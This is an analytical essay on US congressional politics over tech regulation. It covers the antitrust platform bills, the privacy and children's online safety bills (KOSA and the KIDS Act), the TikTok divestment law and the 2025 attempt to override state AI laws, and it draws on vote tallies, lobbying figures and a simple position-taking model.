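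Other Democrats worried about content moderation (platforms' decisions to remove posts, accounts or apps). The self-preferencing bill also barred discrimination among "similarly situated" businesses, so a state attorney general might have sued an app store that removed one social network for tolerating threats and kept another. Free Press, a media advocacy group, raised this objection in June 2021 in *Provision in House Antitrust Package Would Undermine the Fight Against Online Hate*. In the Senate, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Ron Wyden of Oregon said they would support the bill if its sponsors changed it.

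Wording that protected the platforms' right to remove content would have reassured Schatz and Wyden but might have lost Republican support, because some Republicans backed antitrust bills as a way to limit the platforms' power over speech. Gaetz told the House committee that social conservatives hoped a break-up would give their views more room.

Senators in close races had a different reason to avoid a vote. Google, Amazon, Meta and other companies spent more than $120 million on advertisements attacking the bills, according to The Nation's *Big Tech's Monopoly on Congress*, and a yes vote might have brought more such advertising into a senator's race. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, predicted that senators facing an election would turn to subjects voters cared about, which he said did not include tech regulation. If he was right, vulnerable senators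 had little to gain by taking the risk of supporting the bills.

### Were there enough votes?

Cicilline told The Nation at the end of 2022, "If there'd been a vote, all these bills would have passed". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had already disputed this argument in September, saying that if supporters had the votes, "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law" (Edgerton and Birnbaum, *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight*, 2022).

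Leaders control the agenda and can keep a popular bill off the floor, so Schruers is wrong to assume in the reply that they schedule every bill that would pass. Cicilline's claim has a different weakness, which is that it covers several bills, and the House and Senate need different majorities to pass them.

The self-preferencing bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. That meant ten Republicans if all 50 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, and one more for each Democrat who refused. Five Republicans had voted for it in committee. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, told donors in July 2022 that the bill did not have the votes, though his office kept saying he planned to bring it to the floor. Its lead sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, insisted that it would pass and asked for a vote to prove it.

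Schumer may have been reporting an honest vote count, but he may also have wanted to avoid a vote that would expose a split among Democrats. Leaders sometimes hold votes they may lose, as happened in the Senate on crypto in September 2026. His private remark to donors is therefore weak evidence that the bill would have failed, and his refusal to hold a vote is weak evidence of the opposite.

Edgerton and Birnbaum found that the four companies and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and September 2022. The companies and groups would probably have spent much of that anyway, since by Public Citizen's count the four companies had spent even more in the 2020 election cycle, before anyone had introduced the bills. The advertising is better evidence of a special effort, because it was about these bills.

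Schumer had other links to the industry. Lobbyists for Amazon, Apple and other tech companies were raising six-figure sums for the Democratic campaign committees in both chambers while leaders put off the votes, according to Sludge's *Big Tech Lobbyists Butter Up the Dems* (2022). The Nation noted that two of his daughters worked for tech companies. These facts are consistent with Schumer doing the industry a favor, but lobbyists raise money for party committees every election year, whatever bills are pending.

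House leaders also delayed. Steny Hoyer, the majority leader, said in June 2021 that there was "a lot of discussion to be had" before a vote, and appeared eager to win over Californians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's U.S. House members take a rare bipartisan stance* (2021). Californians made up almost a fifth of House Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi. In March 2022 Buck predicted a House vote within two months, but said he did not think Pelosi would bring up the bills without enough votes to pass them. By June he was complaining that Congress had sat on six bills for a year.

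House leaders more likely delayed the bills to avoid a public fight with a large minority of their own members than because the Democratic majority as a whole wanted to stop them. Most Democrats on the committee had supported even the break-up bill.

### The merger-fee vote of September 2022

House leaders did schedule the two general bills, which had passed the committee by the widest margins. They combined these with a third bill, on foreign subsidies to merging companies, and the House voted on the package on September 29, 2022. The industry group NetChoice opposed the package, which would have strengthened enforcement against its member companies. But the package contained none of the new rules for platforms, so representatives could support it at less risk.

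It passed by 242 to 184. The Congressional Record's *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2022* (2022) lists every vote, and sorting the names by party and state gives these totals:

| Members | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Democrats | 29 | 11 | 73% |
| Other Democrats | 174 | 5 | 97% |
| California Republicans | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Other Republicans | 37 | 159 | 19% |

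Party affiliation best matches how members voted. Of the 426 members, 371 (87 percent) were Democrats who voted yes or Republicans who voted no. They may have voted with their party because of pressure or because they agreed with it. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, opposed the wider antitrust effort, and Jordan argued publicly that the package would fund an FTC run by a "woke radical", referring to its chair, Lina Khan. The 39 Republicans who voted yes went against their leaders' position. The Tech Oversight Project (2022), which campaigns against the large platforms, credited vote-counting by Buck and by Charles Grassley, the leading Senate Republican sponsor.

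A member's home state made a difference only among Democrats. A California Democrat was about ten times as likely to vote no as a Democrat from another state, while California Republicans voted much like the rest of their party. Members do not seem to have been mainly protecting large employers at home. All seven Democrats from Washington State, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, voted yes, as did Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who represented much of Silicon Valley. Seven of the 11 California Democrats who voted no came from the southern part of the state.

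The bill on state lawsuits, which several California Democrats criticized before the vote, may be part of the explanation. FastDemocracy's *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2022* lists Lofgren and Swalwell as cosponsors of the merger-fee bill, but they voted against the package that combined it with the bill on state lawsuits.

Contributions match the vote less closely. Lofgren, who voted no, had received $10,000 each from the PACs of Facebook and Google in the 2020 cycle, and Correa, who also voted no, had received $9,000 from Amazon and Google. But Suzan DelBene of Washington, who chaired the New Democrats, voted yes after receiving nearly $95,000 from the PACs and employees of Microsoft and Amazon. Ami Bera of California, who voted no, got 45 percent of his money from corporate PACs, about the same as DelBene's 44 percent. Four members are too few to settle the question. A better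 test would compare contributions across all 40 California Democrats who voted, which would hold party and state constant.

Fear of an election seems to have had little effect on Democrats. Nearly every state had already held its primary, and the general election was less than six weeks away. The companies were attacking the bill in advertisements, which might have made members in close races more cautious. But Elaine Luria of Virginia, Cindy Axne of Iowa and Tom Malinowski of New Jersey all voted yes, and all three lost their seats in November.

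### What the vote implies for the platform bills

The House vote also allows a rough check of Cicilline's claim. If the 219 Democrats and 207 Republicans who voted in September had divided on the break-up bill as the committee did, with 19 of 23 Democrats and 2 of 18 Republicans in favor, the bill would have received about 181 Democratic and 23 Republican votes. That total of 204 is ten short of the 214 needed.

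By the same calculation, the full House vote on the self-preferencing bill would be closer. All 25 Democrats and 19 Republicans on the committee voted, and the result was 24 to 20, so one more Democrat than Republican crossed party lines. If between one and four Republicans did, the bill would get between 212 and 219 votes, which is nearly a tie.

This method overestimated support for the merger-fee bill. Twenty-four Democrats and five Republicans had supported it in committee, which implies at least 275 votes in the full House, but the package received only 242. Most of the missing votes were Republican.

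Sponsoring the self-preferencing bill did not guarantee a vote for the September package either. The U.S. House's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022) lists at least nine Republican sponsors, of whom three voted for the package, five voted against it and one did not vote. Those five might still have voted for the bill they had sponsored, because a Republican could consistently support rules for platforms and oppose a larger budget for Khan's FTC.

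Cicilline was therefore probably wrong about the break-up bill, and the self-preferencing bill could have gone either way in the House. Democratic leaders might have won over some doubters by pressing them, but they never publicly tried. The Senate is harder to judge because the only public test was a committee vote in which some supporters had reservations.

### What became of the bills

Congress added the merger fees and the rule on state lawsuits to the government funding law it passed in December 2022. It left out the self-preferencing and app store bills at Schumer's request, according to The Nation. "He said he'd allow a vote and then he didn't", said Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, which had campaigned for the bills. Schumer's argument about votes was weaker by then, because senators would not have had to vote on the bills separately. But a funding law needs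 support from both parties, and Republican leaders who disliked the bills could have objected too. Marshall Steinbaum, an economist who helped plan the campaign, blamed its strategy. He thought supporters had written narrow bills to attract Republicans and could then press for them only through Schumer.

The House committee did not file its report on the self-preferencing bill until December 21, 2022, a year and a half after approving it and less than two weeks before the bill expired.

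Senators reintroduced the Open App Markets Act in 2025. Grassley and Klobuchar reintroduced the self-preferencing bill in June 2026, with Josh Hawley, Cory Booker and Richard Durbin among the cosponsors. Roll Call reported that it now covers platforms that reach at least 34 percent of Americans over 12 and whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue. The software companies Mozilla, Proton and Replit endorsed it, while Apple published a rebuttal. Grassley chairs the committee that has the bill, so he decides whether it gets a markup. Four of the six Republicans who voted against the 2022 version were still on the committee in June, and two of those four, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis, will leave the Senate in January.

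The industry has also changed its argument to suit the government in office. In 2021 Jordan warned Republicans that the bills would empower President Biden's FTC. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group launched with funding from Amazon, Google and Facebook, now warns that the bill would give sweeping powers to Trump's Justice Department and FTC, according to MLex's *US Big Tech bill turns content moderation disputes into antitrust enforcement* (2026). That objection will matter more from January, when Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor while Trump's appointees still enforce the antitrust laws.

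## Privacy and children's online safety bills

Bills on privacy and children's safety have won much larger majorities than the antitrust bills did, and most of them have still failed. Congress did quickly pass a 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. These are the main recorded votes, with each bill's fate:

| Bill | Recorded votes | What happened next |
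|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | House committee 53–2 | No floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | None | The chair cancelled the committee session |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Senate 91–3 | No House floor vote |
| KIDS Act (2026) | House 267–117 | Leading senators rejected it |
| TikTok law (2024) | House committee 50–0, House 352–65 | Law within 50 days of introduction |

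### California and the 2022 privacy bill

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so states have written their own. California passed the first broad one in 2018, and its voters strengthened it in 2020. Many companies then asked for a single federal law. Public Citizen noted that in 2021 Facebook was paying for advertisements in political newsletters that called for "updated internet regulations". Business groups wanted a federal law that would override state laws and give individuals no right to sue. Consumer groups wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, with a right for individuals to sue.

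The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was a compromise. It would have let companies collect only the data they needed for purposes listed in the bill, and let people sue them after a two-year delay. In exchange, it would have overridden most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in July 2022, after rejecting an amendment by Anna Eshoo that would have let states keep stronger rules. Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, cast the only votes against the bill.

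In September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose district is in San Francisco, praised the committee's work but said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. The state's governor and its privacy agency had made the same objection. It was disputable, since the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that the federal bill was stronger than California's law on most points, and the committee had amended it so that the state's agency could enforce it. Pelosi had a stronger argument when she said that states must be able to respond to new technology, because Congress revises its privacy laws so rarely that a limit on state action adopted in 2022 might have lasted for decades.

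Speaker Pelosi never brought the bill to the floor, but there is little sign that a primary threat influenced her. California had held its primary in June, before the committee voted, and her seat was safe. Donor influence doesn't fit well either, because her objection protected a state law that many companies wanted Congress to override. Still, the bill's failure suited some businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft, partly because individuals could sue under it.

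The main rival explanation is that the bill may already have been failing in the Senate when Pelosi stopped it. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered the bill's enforcement provisions too weak and did not take it up. A House vote would have set California Democrats against their colleagues over a bill with no obvious way to pass the Senate.

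Chung (2021), in *The barrier blocking Big Tech regulation*, blamed Congress's inaction on the industry's contributions to nearly every member of the committees that handle privacy. Yet 53 members of one of those committees voted for the bill the next year. Chung also pointed out, however, that members can ask hostile questions at hearings without consequence, and the same may be true of a committee vote if the member expects someone else to stop the bill.

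### The cancelled session of 2024

Cantwell wrote the next version with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who by then chaired the House committee. They released their American Privacy Rights Act in April 2024. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue. A subcommittee approved it by voice vote in May. McMorris Rodgers scheduled the full committee's session for June 27 but cancelled it minutes before it was due to begin.

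House Republican leaders had turned against the bill. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, objected to the right to sue, and the press reported before the session that the leaders would not bring the bill to the floor even if the committee approved it. McMorris Rodgers had already tried to make the bill more acceptable to conservatives. Her June draft dropped protections against discriminatory uses of data, and civil rights groups then urged the committee not to go ahead. The change lost her support on the left and did not win over the leaders.

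Fear of a primary or of losing donors cannot explain the chair's decision, because McMorris Rodgers had announced in February that she would retire. But even a retiring chair needs the leaders to schedule a bill, and her independence did not help her with that.

The leaders' own motives are harder to judge. Conservatives have long opposed laws that allow private lawsuits, so Scalise's objection may have been a matter of principle. But the advertising industry and other business groups had also lobbied against the bill. California officials opposed it too, for the reason they had given in 2022. The full committee never voted on the bill, so there is no voting record against which to test these explanations.

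### The Kids Online Safety Act in 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. It would require platforms to give minors' accounts protective settings by default and to offer tools for parents. Its most disputed provision, the duty of care, would cover harms such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use when a platform's design features cause them in minors.

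If a 14-year-old watches one video about dieting and the app then recommends 200 more, the FTC could argue under the duty of care that the company designed its recommendations carelessly. The company would answer that the videos are lawful speech and that the government is punishing it for showing them. Much of the debate over the bill is about whether a court could separate the design from the speech.

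The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA in July 2023, but Axios (2023) reported that Schumer still had to find floor time for it. Some senators wanted changes first because gay and transgender groups feared that officials would use the law against online communities that help young people. The sponsors later removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, and several of those groups dropped their opposition. Schumer brought the bill to the floor a year after the committee vote. After voting 86 to 1 to end debate, the Senate passed it on July 30, 2024, with only Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden opposed.

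Snap, Microsoft and X supported the bill, and Apple endorsed it in 2025. Meta and Google opposed it, mostly through trade groups such as NetChoice. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also objected, arguing that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid being sued.

In September 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote, but Speaker Mike Johnson never scheduled a floor vote. He said he supported the bill's purpose but worried that the text was too broad and would restrict speech. Some conservatives feared that an FTC run by Democrats would use the bill's duty of care against anti-abortion material.

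Johnson's refusal is hard to explain as obedience to donors in general, because donors disagreed. In December X negotiated changes to the text with the sponsors, and its owner, Elon Musk, called on Congress to pass the bill. Musk had just spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump, making him one of the most valuable donors any party has had, but Johnson still declined. That same week Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana, the home state of Johnson and Scalise, and campaigners for the bill were suspicious. The timing proves little, because companies plan projects of that size long before announcing them, and no evidence of a bargain has emerged. Meta may have influenced the leaders through lobbying, but the free-speech objection would be enough to explain their decision.

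### Votes on bills that may never become law

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that legislators spend much of their effort on position-taking, meaning public statements and votes that please constituents whether or not they change any law. Legislators have an ideal opportunity for position-taking when everyone expects the other chamber to stop a bill.

The reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. Let *b* be what a senator gains with voters by voting yes, *c* what the senator would lose if the bill became law, and *p* the chance that it does. The loss might come from firms that must now obey the law, or from users who resent it. A yes vote is worthwhile if:

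*b > p × c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yes vote adds 2 points to a senator's margin and the bill becoming law subtracts 10. If the bill has a 10 percent chance of becoming law, the expected loss is 1 point, and the senator votes yes. At 50 percent the expected loss is 5 points, and the senator votes no despite having the same opinion of the bill. The break-even chance is 20 percent.

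A super PAC could still punish senators for the vote itself, and a low *p* would not protect them from that. But a group that wants its threats to work has little reason to spend money punishing votes that did it no harm. The 91 votes for KOSA are therefore weak evidence that 91 senators would defy Meta and Google if their votes would decide the outcome.

Senators could not be certain in July 2024 that the House would drop the bill, and dozens had cosponsored it well before the vote. However, the bill they passed also contained a separate children's privacy measure by Edward Markey. Markey voted yes, but his office has since repeated his concern that KOSA could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" (Senator Edward Markey's office, 2026). His 2024 vote does not show how he would have voted on KOSA alone.

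The three senators who voted no had all won reelection in 2022, so none would face voters again until 2028. Three senators chosen at random would all be among the 34 senators in that position about 4 percent of the time. This fits the idea that voting against a children's safety bill is dangerous close to an election, but the sample is only three people, and Paul and Wyden have opposed government control of online speech for years. Most senators who were equally far from an election voted yes.

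### The House package of 2026

The House acted first in 2026. An all-Republican working group wrote the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, The Record reported, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it along party lines on March 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). The bill combined 12 measures, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care.

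The package's effect on state law was again the obstacle. In May a bipartisan group of 45 state attorneys general warned that it could stop states from enforcing stronger protections for children. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, then made a deal with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey. The new text let states pass stricter laws, including laws with a duty of care, and added privacy protections for minors (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). It also left out any override of state AI laws.

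Guthrie needed Democrats. The leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, and Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026) records 267 votes for it and 117 against. With 384 members voting, the two-thirds requirement was 256, so the bill would have failed if 12 supporters had switched sides. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, gives this breakdown:

| Party | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
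|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 162 | 32 | 84% |
| Democrats | 104 | 85 | 55% |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | |

The 162 Republicans would not have been enough even for a simple majority, so Democrats were able to make their support conditional on states remaining free to pass stricter laws. In 2022, disagreement over state law had helped to stop a privacy bill with much wider support in committee.

Legislators could vote against this bill for opposite reasons. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told Politico that the attorneys general's warning had weighed heavily with her, although the attorneys general had written before Guthrie and Pallone changed the text (*Kids' safety package wins House approval*, 2026). Thomas Massie, who had lost his primary a month earlier, called the package dangerous to privacy. Civil liberties groups shared that objection. McKinney (2026), in *The House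 Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, gave the EFF's view that the bill seeks to control Americans' web browsing and private messages. Another EFF analyst warned that the bill would lead services to check everyone's age, since they would be liable for users they "know" to be minors.

The motives behind the "yes" votes are just as hard to determine. Ted Lieu of California called the bill "a good first step" and said he would have written it differently, but that Democrats were not in the majority. Bill Foster of Illinois told Politico that members have to vote for imperfect things all the time. These are reasonable grounds for supporting a compromise, but a member who only wanted something to campaign on could have given the same explanations. Blumenthal had called the House version "dead in the Senate" a week before the vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids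 Safety Bill* (2026), so representatives had been warned that the bill might never become law.

### What firms gained from the House text

NetChoice opposed both chambers' bills on free-speech grounds but called the House text "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The House bill would require "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drugs, but not eating disorders, depression or anxiety. An industry source told Roll Call that companies know how to work with a reasonableness standard, while the duty of care is less tested.

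Cantwell argued that companies could also use the House bill to get lawsuits dismissed, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone replied that the bill expressly leaves states free to adopt stronger laws. They disagreed about how courts would interpret the bill, and a representative could sincerely have believed either one.

Members could not amend the bill under suspension, so no representative had to vote for or against the duty of care. In *House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson's office could therefore present the result as holding "big tech accountable" without leaders having to defeat the stricter rule in public. If firms influenced the outcome, they probably did so while committee staff and leaders settled the text. A study of roll calls would miss that influence and count 267 votes against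 the industry.

Voters gave members a reason to support some kind of children's online safety bill. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) presented the issue as a test of the party's claim to be pro-family. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton and James Talarico agreed on almost nothing else, but both attacked social media's effects on children, according to CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans*. Any primary pressure on this subject would therefore push members of either party against the platforms. No prominent challenger in 2026 is known to have beaten an incumbent by arguing that the incumbent was too hard on the platforms over children's safety.

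House leaders might accept some unpopularity for opposing the duty of care because they believe it is unconstitutional, but they might also do so to please firms that can help them in other ways. Their willingness to take a political hit is therefore not enough to show that the provision is extreme, although one of its critics told The Record that it does. Distrust of Biden's FTC was not the whole reason for their resistance. Conservatives had feared what Democrats at the agency would do with the duty of care, yet House leaders still left it out when Trump's appointees ran the agency, though they may have been thinking about later administrations.

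### The Senate's answer

Senate supporters of KOSA also needed a committee chair to schedule a vote. At a rally in May 2026, parents who blame social media for their children's deaths chanted "Mark it up" at Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, CT Mirror reported. Cruz promised a vote but did not firmly commit to a date. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The rally may have hurried Cruz, although he already supported the bill.

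The voice vote did not record who supported the bill. At the same session, the committee recorded names on a bill requiring pornography sites to verify ages, and that vote split 15 to 13 along party lines. Blackburn told colleagues that Congress would make KOSA law "in spite of all the money that they have" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

By then the bill had about 75 cosponsors, more than enough to end debate, but it was held up because its Senate supporters and House leaders would not accept each other's text. Blackburn had also been negotiating with the White House to pair KOSA with an override of some state AI laws, which added a separate dispute. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Trump and Cruz seemed reluctant to back her package, partly because of the House's competing bill.

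Like the CLARITY Act, both children's bills will expire in January unless the chambers agree first. Cosponsoring KOSA has carried little risk while Johnson could stop it, but he will no longer control the House floor. If Democratic leaders there are willing to pass the duty of care, *p* will rise sharply, and senators will have to decide whether they want the law. If some then withdraw their names or raise new objections to the text, that will be the best evidence so far of position-taking. House Democrats may not be willing, however, since 104 of them have already voted for a version without the duty of care.

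### The TikTok law

The TikTok bill moved much faster. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on March 5, 2024. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, about six months to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and web hosting. Supporters said the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or change what they saw on the app.

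TikTok responded with a notice urging users to call their representatives, and calls swamped congressional offices. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, March 7. Many members treated the campaign as proof that the app could be used for political influence. ByteDance had also spent more than $8 million on federal lobbying in 2023.

Six days later the House passed the bill, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favor and 15 Republicans and 50 Democrats against. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but now opposed the bill. He had recently met Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor whose investment firm owned a large stake in ByteDance, though Trump said they had not discussed TikTok. Few states had held their primaries by then, so most House Republicans seeking another term still faced one. Even so, 93 percent of the Republicans who voted went against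 Trump, who was about to become their presidential nominee. He had not threatened anyone over the bill, and without a threat his opposition apparently had little effect.

The Senate was slower, and its leaders did not commit to a vote. Johnson then put a revised version, which allowed up to a year for the sale, into a package of foreign aid bills that many senators urgently wanted to pass. The House approved the part containing it by 360 to 58 on April 20. The Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18 three days later, and President Biden signed it the next day. Senators never voted on TikTok alone, so the 79 votes reflect support for the aid and are weak evidence of how many senators would have opposed ByteDance.

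Leaders' support explains the TikTok bill's speed better than the strength of opinion in Congress does. KOSA won a larger share of the Senate but got no House vote, while the TikTok bill had the support of the Speaker and the White House and was part of a package that Congress could not easily let fail. But TikTok was an easier decision for leaders, because the bill dealt with one foreign-owned company, left state privacy laws alone and raised a question of national security. ByteDance also lacked the allies that Meta and Google had on KOSA. Its American rivals stood to gain from TikTok's removal, and Meta had hired a Republican consulting firm in 2022 to spread criticism of the app. The vote shows that heavy lobbying can fail, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the same leaders took on several large American platforms at once.

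## The attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Many firms' main goal in AI legislation has been to override state law, which was only one term of a larger bargain in the privacy and children's safety bills. Congress has passed few binding rules for AI developers, while nearly 100 state AI laws were in force by July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. OpenAI and the largest platforms favored a single national standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the first attempt to override state laws, a ten-year ban on state regulation. Opposing the industry on these bills therefore mostly means voting to leave state laws in place.

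### A ten-year ban inside a tax bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put the ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax cuts, spending cuts and border money that President Trump wanted. The package was always close to failing. The House Budget Committee approved it late on a Sunday night by 17 to 16, with four members answering "present" (House Budget Committee, *On Favorably Reporting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to the House*, 2025). If those four had voted no, the package would have lost 17 to 20.

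Three days later, at 11:50 p.m., leaders called up the rule for debate, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The rule waived all procedural objections to considering the bill, and members could not offer floor amendments or ask for a separate vote on the AI section. The House passed the package the next morning by 215 to 214, with one Republican voting present, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). No Democrat voted for it, and only two Republicans voted against.

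Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes. On June 3 she wrote that she had not known about the section, which took up parts of two pages, and would have voted no if she had, the Washington Examiner reported. Two days later she told a hearing that she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk. If one member had switched from yes to no, the package would have failed, 214 to 215. Leaders might still have found the votes to pass it, since one Republican had voted present and two had missed the vote.

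Other evidence makes Greene's claim of ignorance believable, though such claims are easy to make after a backlash. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, told a town hall that he had not known about a different section, which limited judges' power to punish people for contempt of court, according to a news report reposted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Even members who had read the section had little reason to vote against the package because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican gives the tax cuts and the president's goodwill a value of 20 and the ban on state AI laws a value of minus 3. The package is worth 17, so the member votes yes. If 200 Republicans feel the same way, the House passes a ban that would get almost no votes on its own. Trump had also threatened to back primary challengers against Republicans who opposed the package, and the threat applied even to members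 who objected only to the two pages on AI.

### The Senate deal and its collapse

Republicans used budget reconciliation for the package, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Each provision of a reconciliation bill must have a real effect on the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, instead made states stop enforcing those laws if they wanted federal broadband grants.

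The amount of money at stake was also disputed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said a revised text still put $42 billion at risk, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that the final ban applied to states seeking a share of $500 million in new money. Divided evenly, $42 billion is $840 million a state, which few governors could refuse, but $500 million is $10 million a state, which California or New York could have turned down to keep its laws.

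Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, by Cantwell's count. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Marsha Blackburn planned an amendment to remove the section, and Cruz negotiated with her on the last weekend of June to dissuade her. Their agreement cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, Axios (2025) reported. The second exemption mattered in Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act bans using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent.

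The exemptions were conditional, and critics said states would still have been unable to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A company sued for cloning a singer's voice could have argued that checking every voice for consent was such a burden. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell said the deal would let Meta and TikTok escape lawsuits from parents and school districts.

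On Monday night Blackburn gave up on the agreement, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole section. Cruz withdrew the compromise. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate adopted the Blackburn and Cantwell amendment by 99 to 1, which the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists as Vote No. 363. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

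The Senate then passed the package by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy, and Trump signed it the next day.

### How many of the 99 opposed the ban?

Republicans held 53 seats, and removing the ban took 51 votes if Vance would break a tie to keep it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the ban. Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had put their names to the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had publicly opposed the ban. Once Blackburn changed sides, there were 51 votes to remove it, and a Republican who voted to keep it would have annoyed governors and parents' groups without saving it.

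If only those four Republicans had opposed the ban and the other 49 had wanted it, the tally could still have been 99 to 1, because senators had no reason to defend a position that was going to lose. The number of Republicans who firmly opposed it could therefore be anywhere from four to 52. Senators could vote against a ban that they might have accepted a day earlier, just as they could vote for the children's safety bill without expecting it to become law.

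There is direct evidence that some senators would have supported a ban. Blackburn had agreed to a five-year ban that weekend. Cruz said on the floor that the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz's prediction was too confident, because with Blackburn on his side and the other three Republicans still opposed, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and Vance would have had to break the tie. Still, the ban came within one senator of surviving in some form, which the recorded vote does not show.

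Leaders also had a reason to drop the section, because at 6 a.m., two hours after the vote, they still did not have 50 votes for the package, according to The Washington Times (2025). Three Republicans voted against the package, the most that could do so without defeating it. Trump had threatened Republicans over the tax bill as a whole, but there is no sign that he threatened anyone over the AI section. Without that pressure, and once senators could vote on the section by itself, hardly anyone was willing to defend it in public.

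Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the ban, although he opposed the tax package. He had just announced his retirement, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He would never face a primary again, so his vote is what we would expect if voters or governors were holding other Republicans back. But Mitch McConnell was also retiring, and he voted to strike the ban.

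### The policy dispute

Supporters of an override argue that an AI model is one product, trained once and sold everywhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was very difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". California, for example, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere, but then it is following New York's rule in Ohio, whose voters had no say in it. Large companies can also afford lawyers in every state more easily than small ones can. Supporters of the ban said complying with so many rules would slow American firms in their competition with China.

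Opponents reply that Congress has offered little to replace the state laws it would override. The 2025 ban contained no federal safety rules. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that states were protecting children and entertainers while Congress failed to act. Cantwell cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, which have little to do with how a developer trains a model. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that a ban would let companies market dangerous products with "no rules and no accountability".

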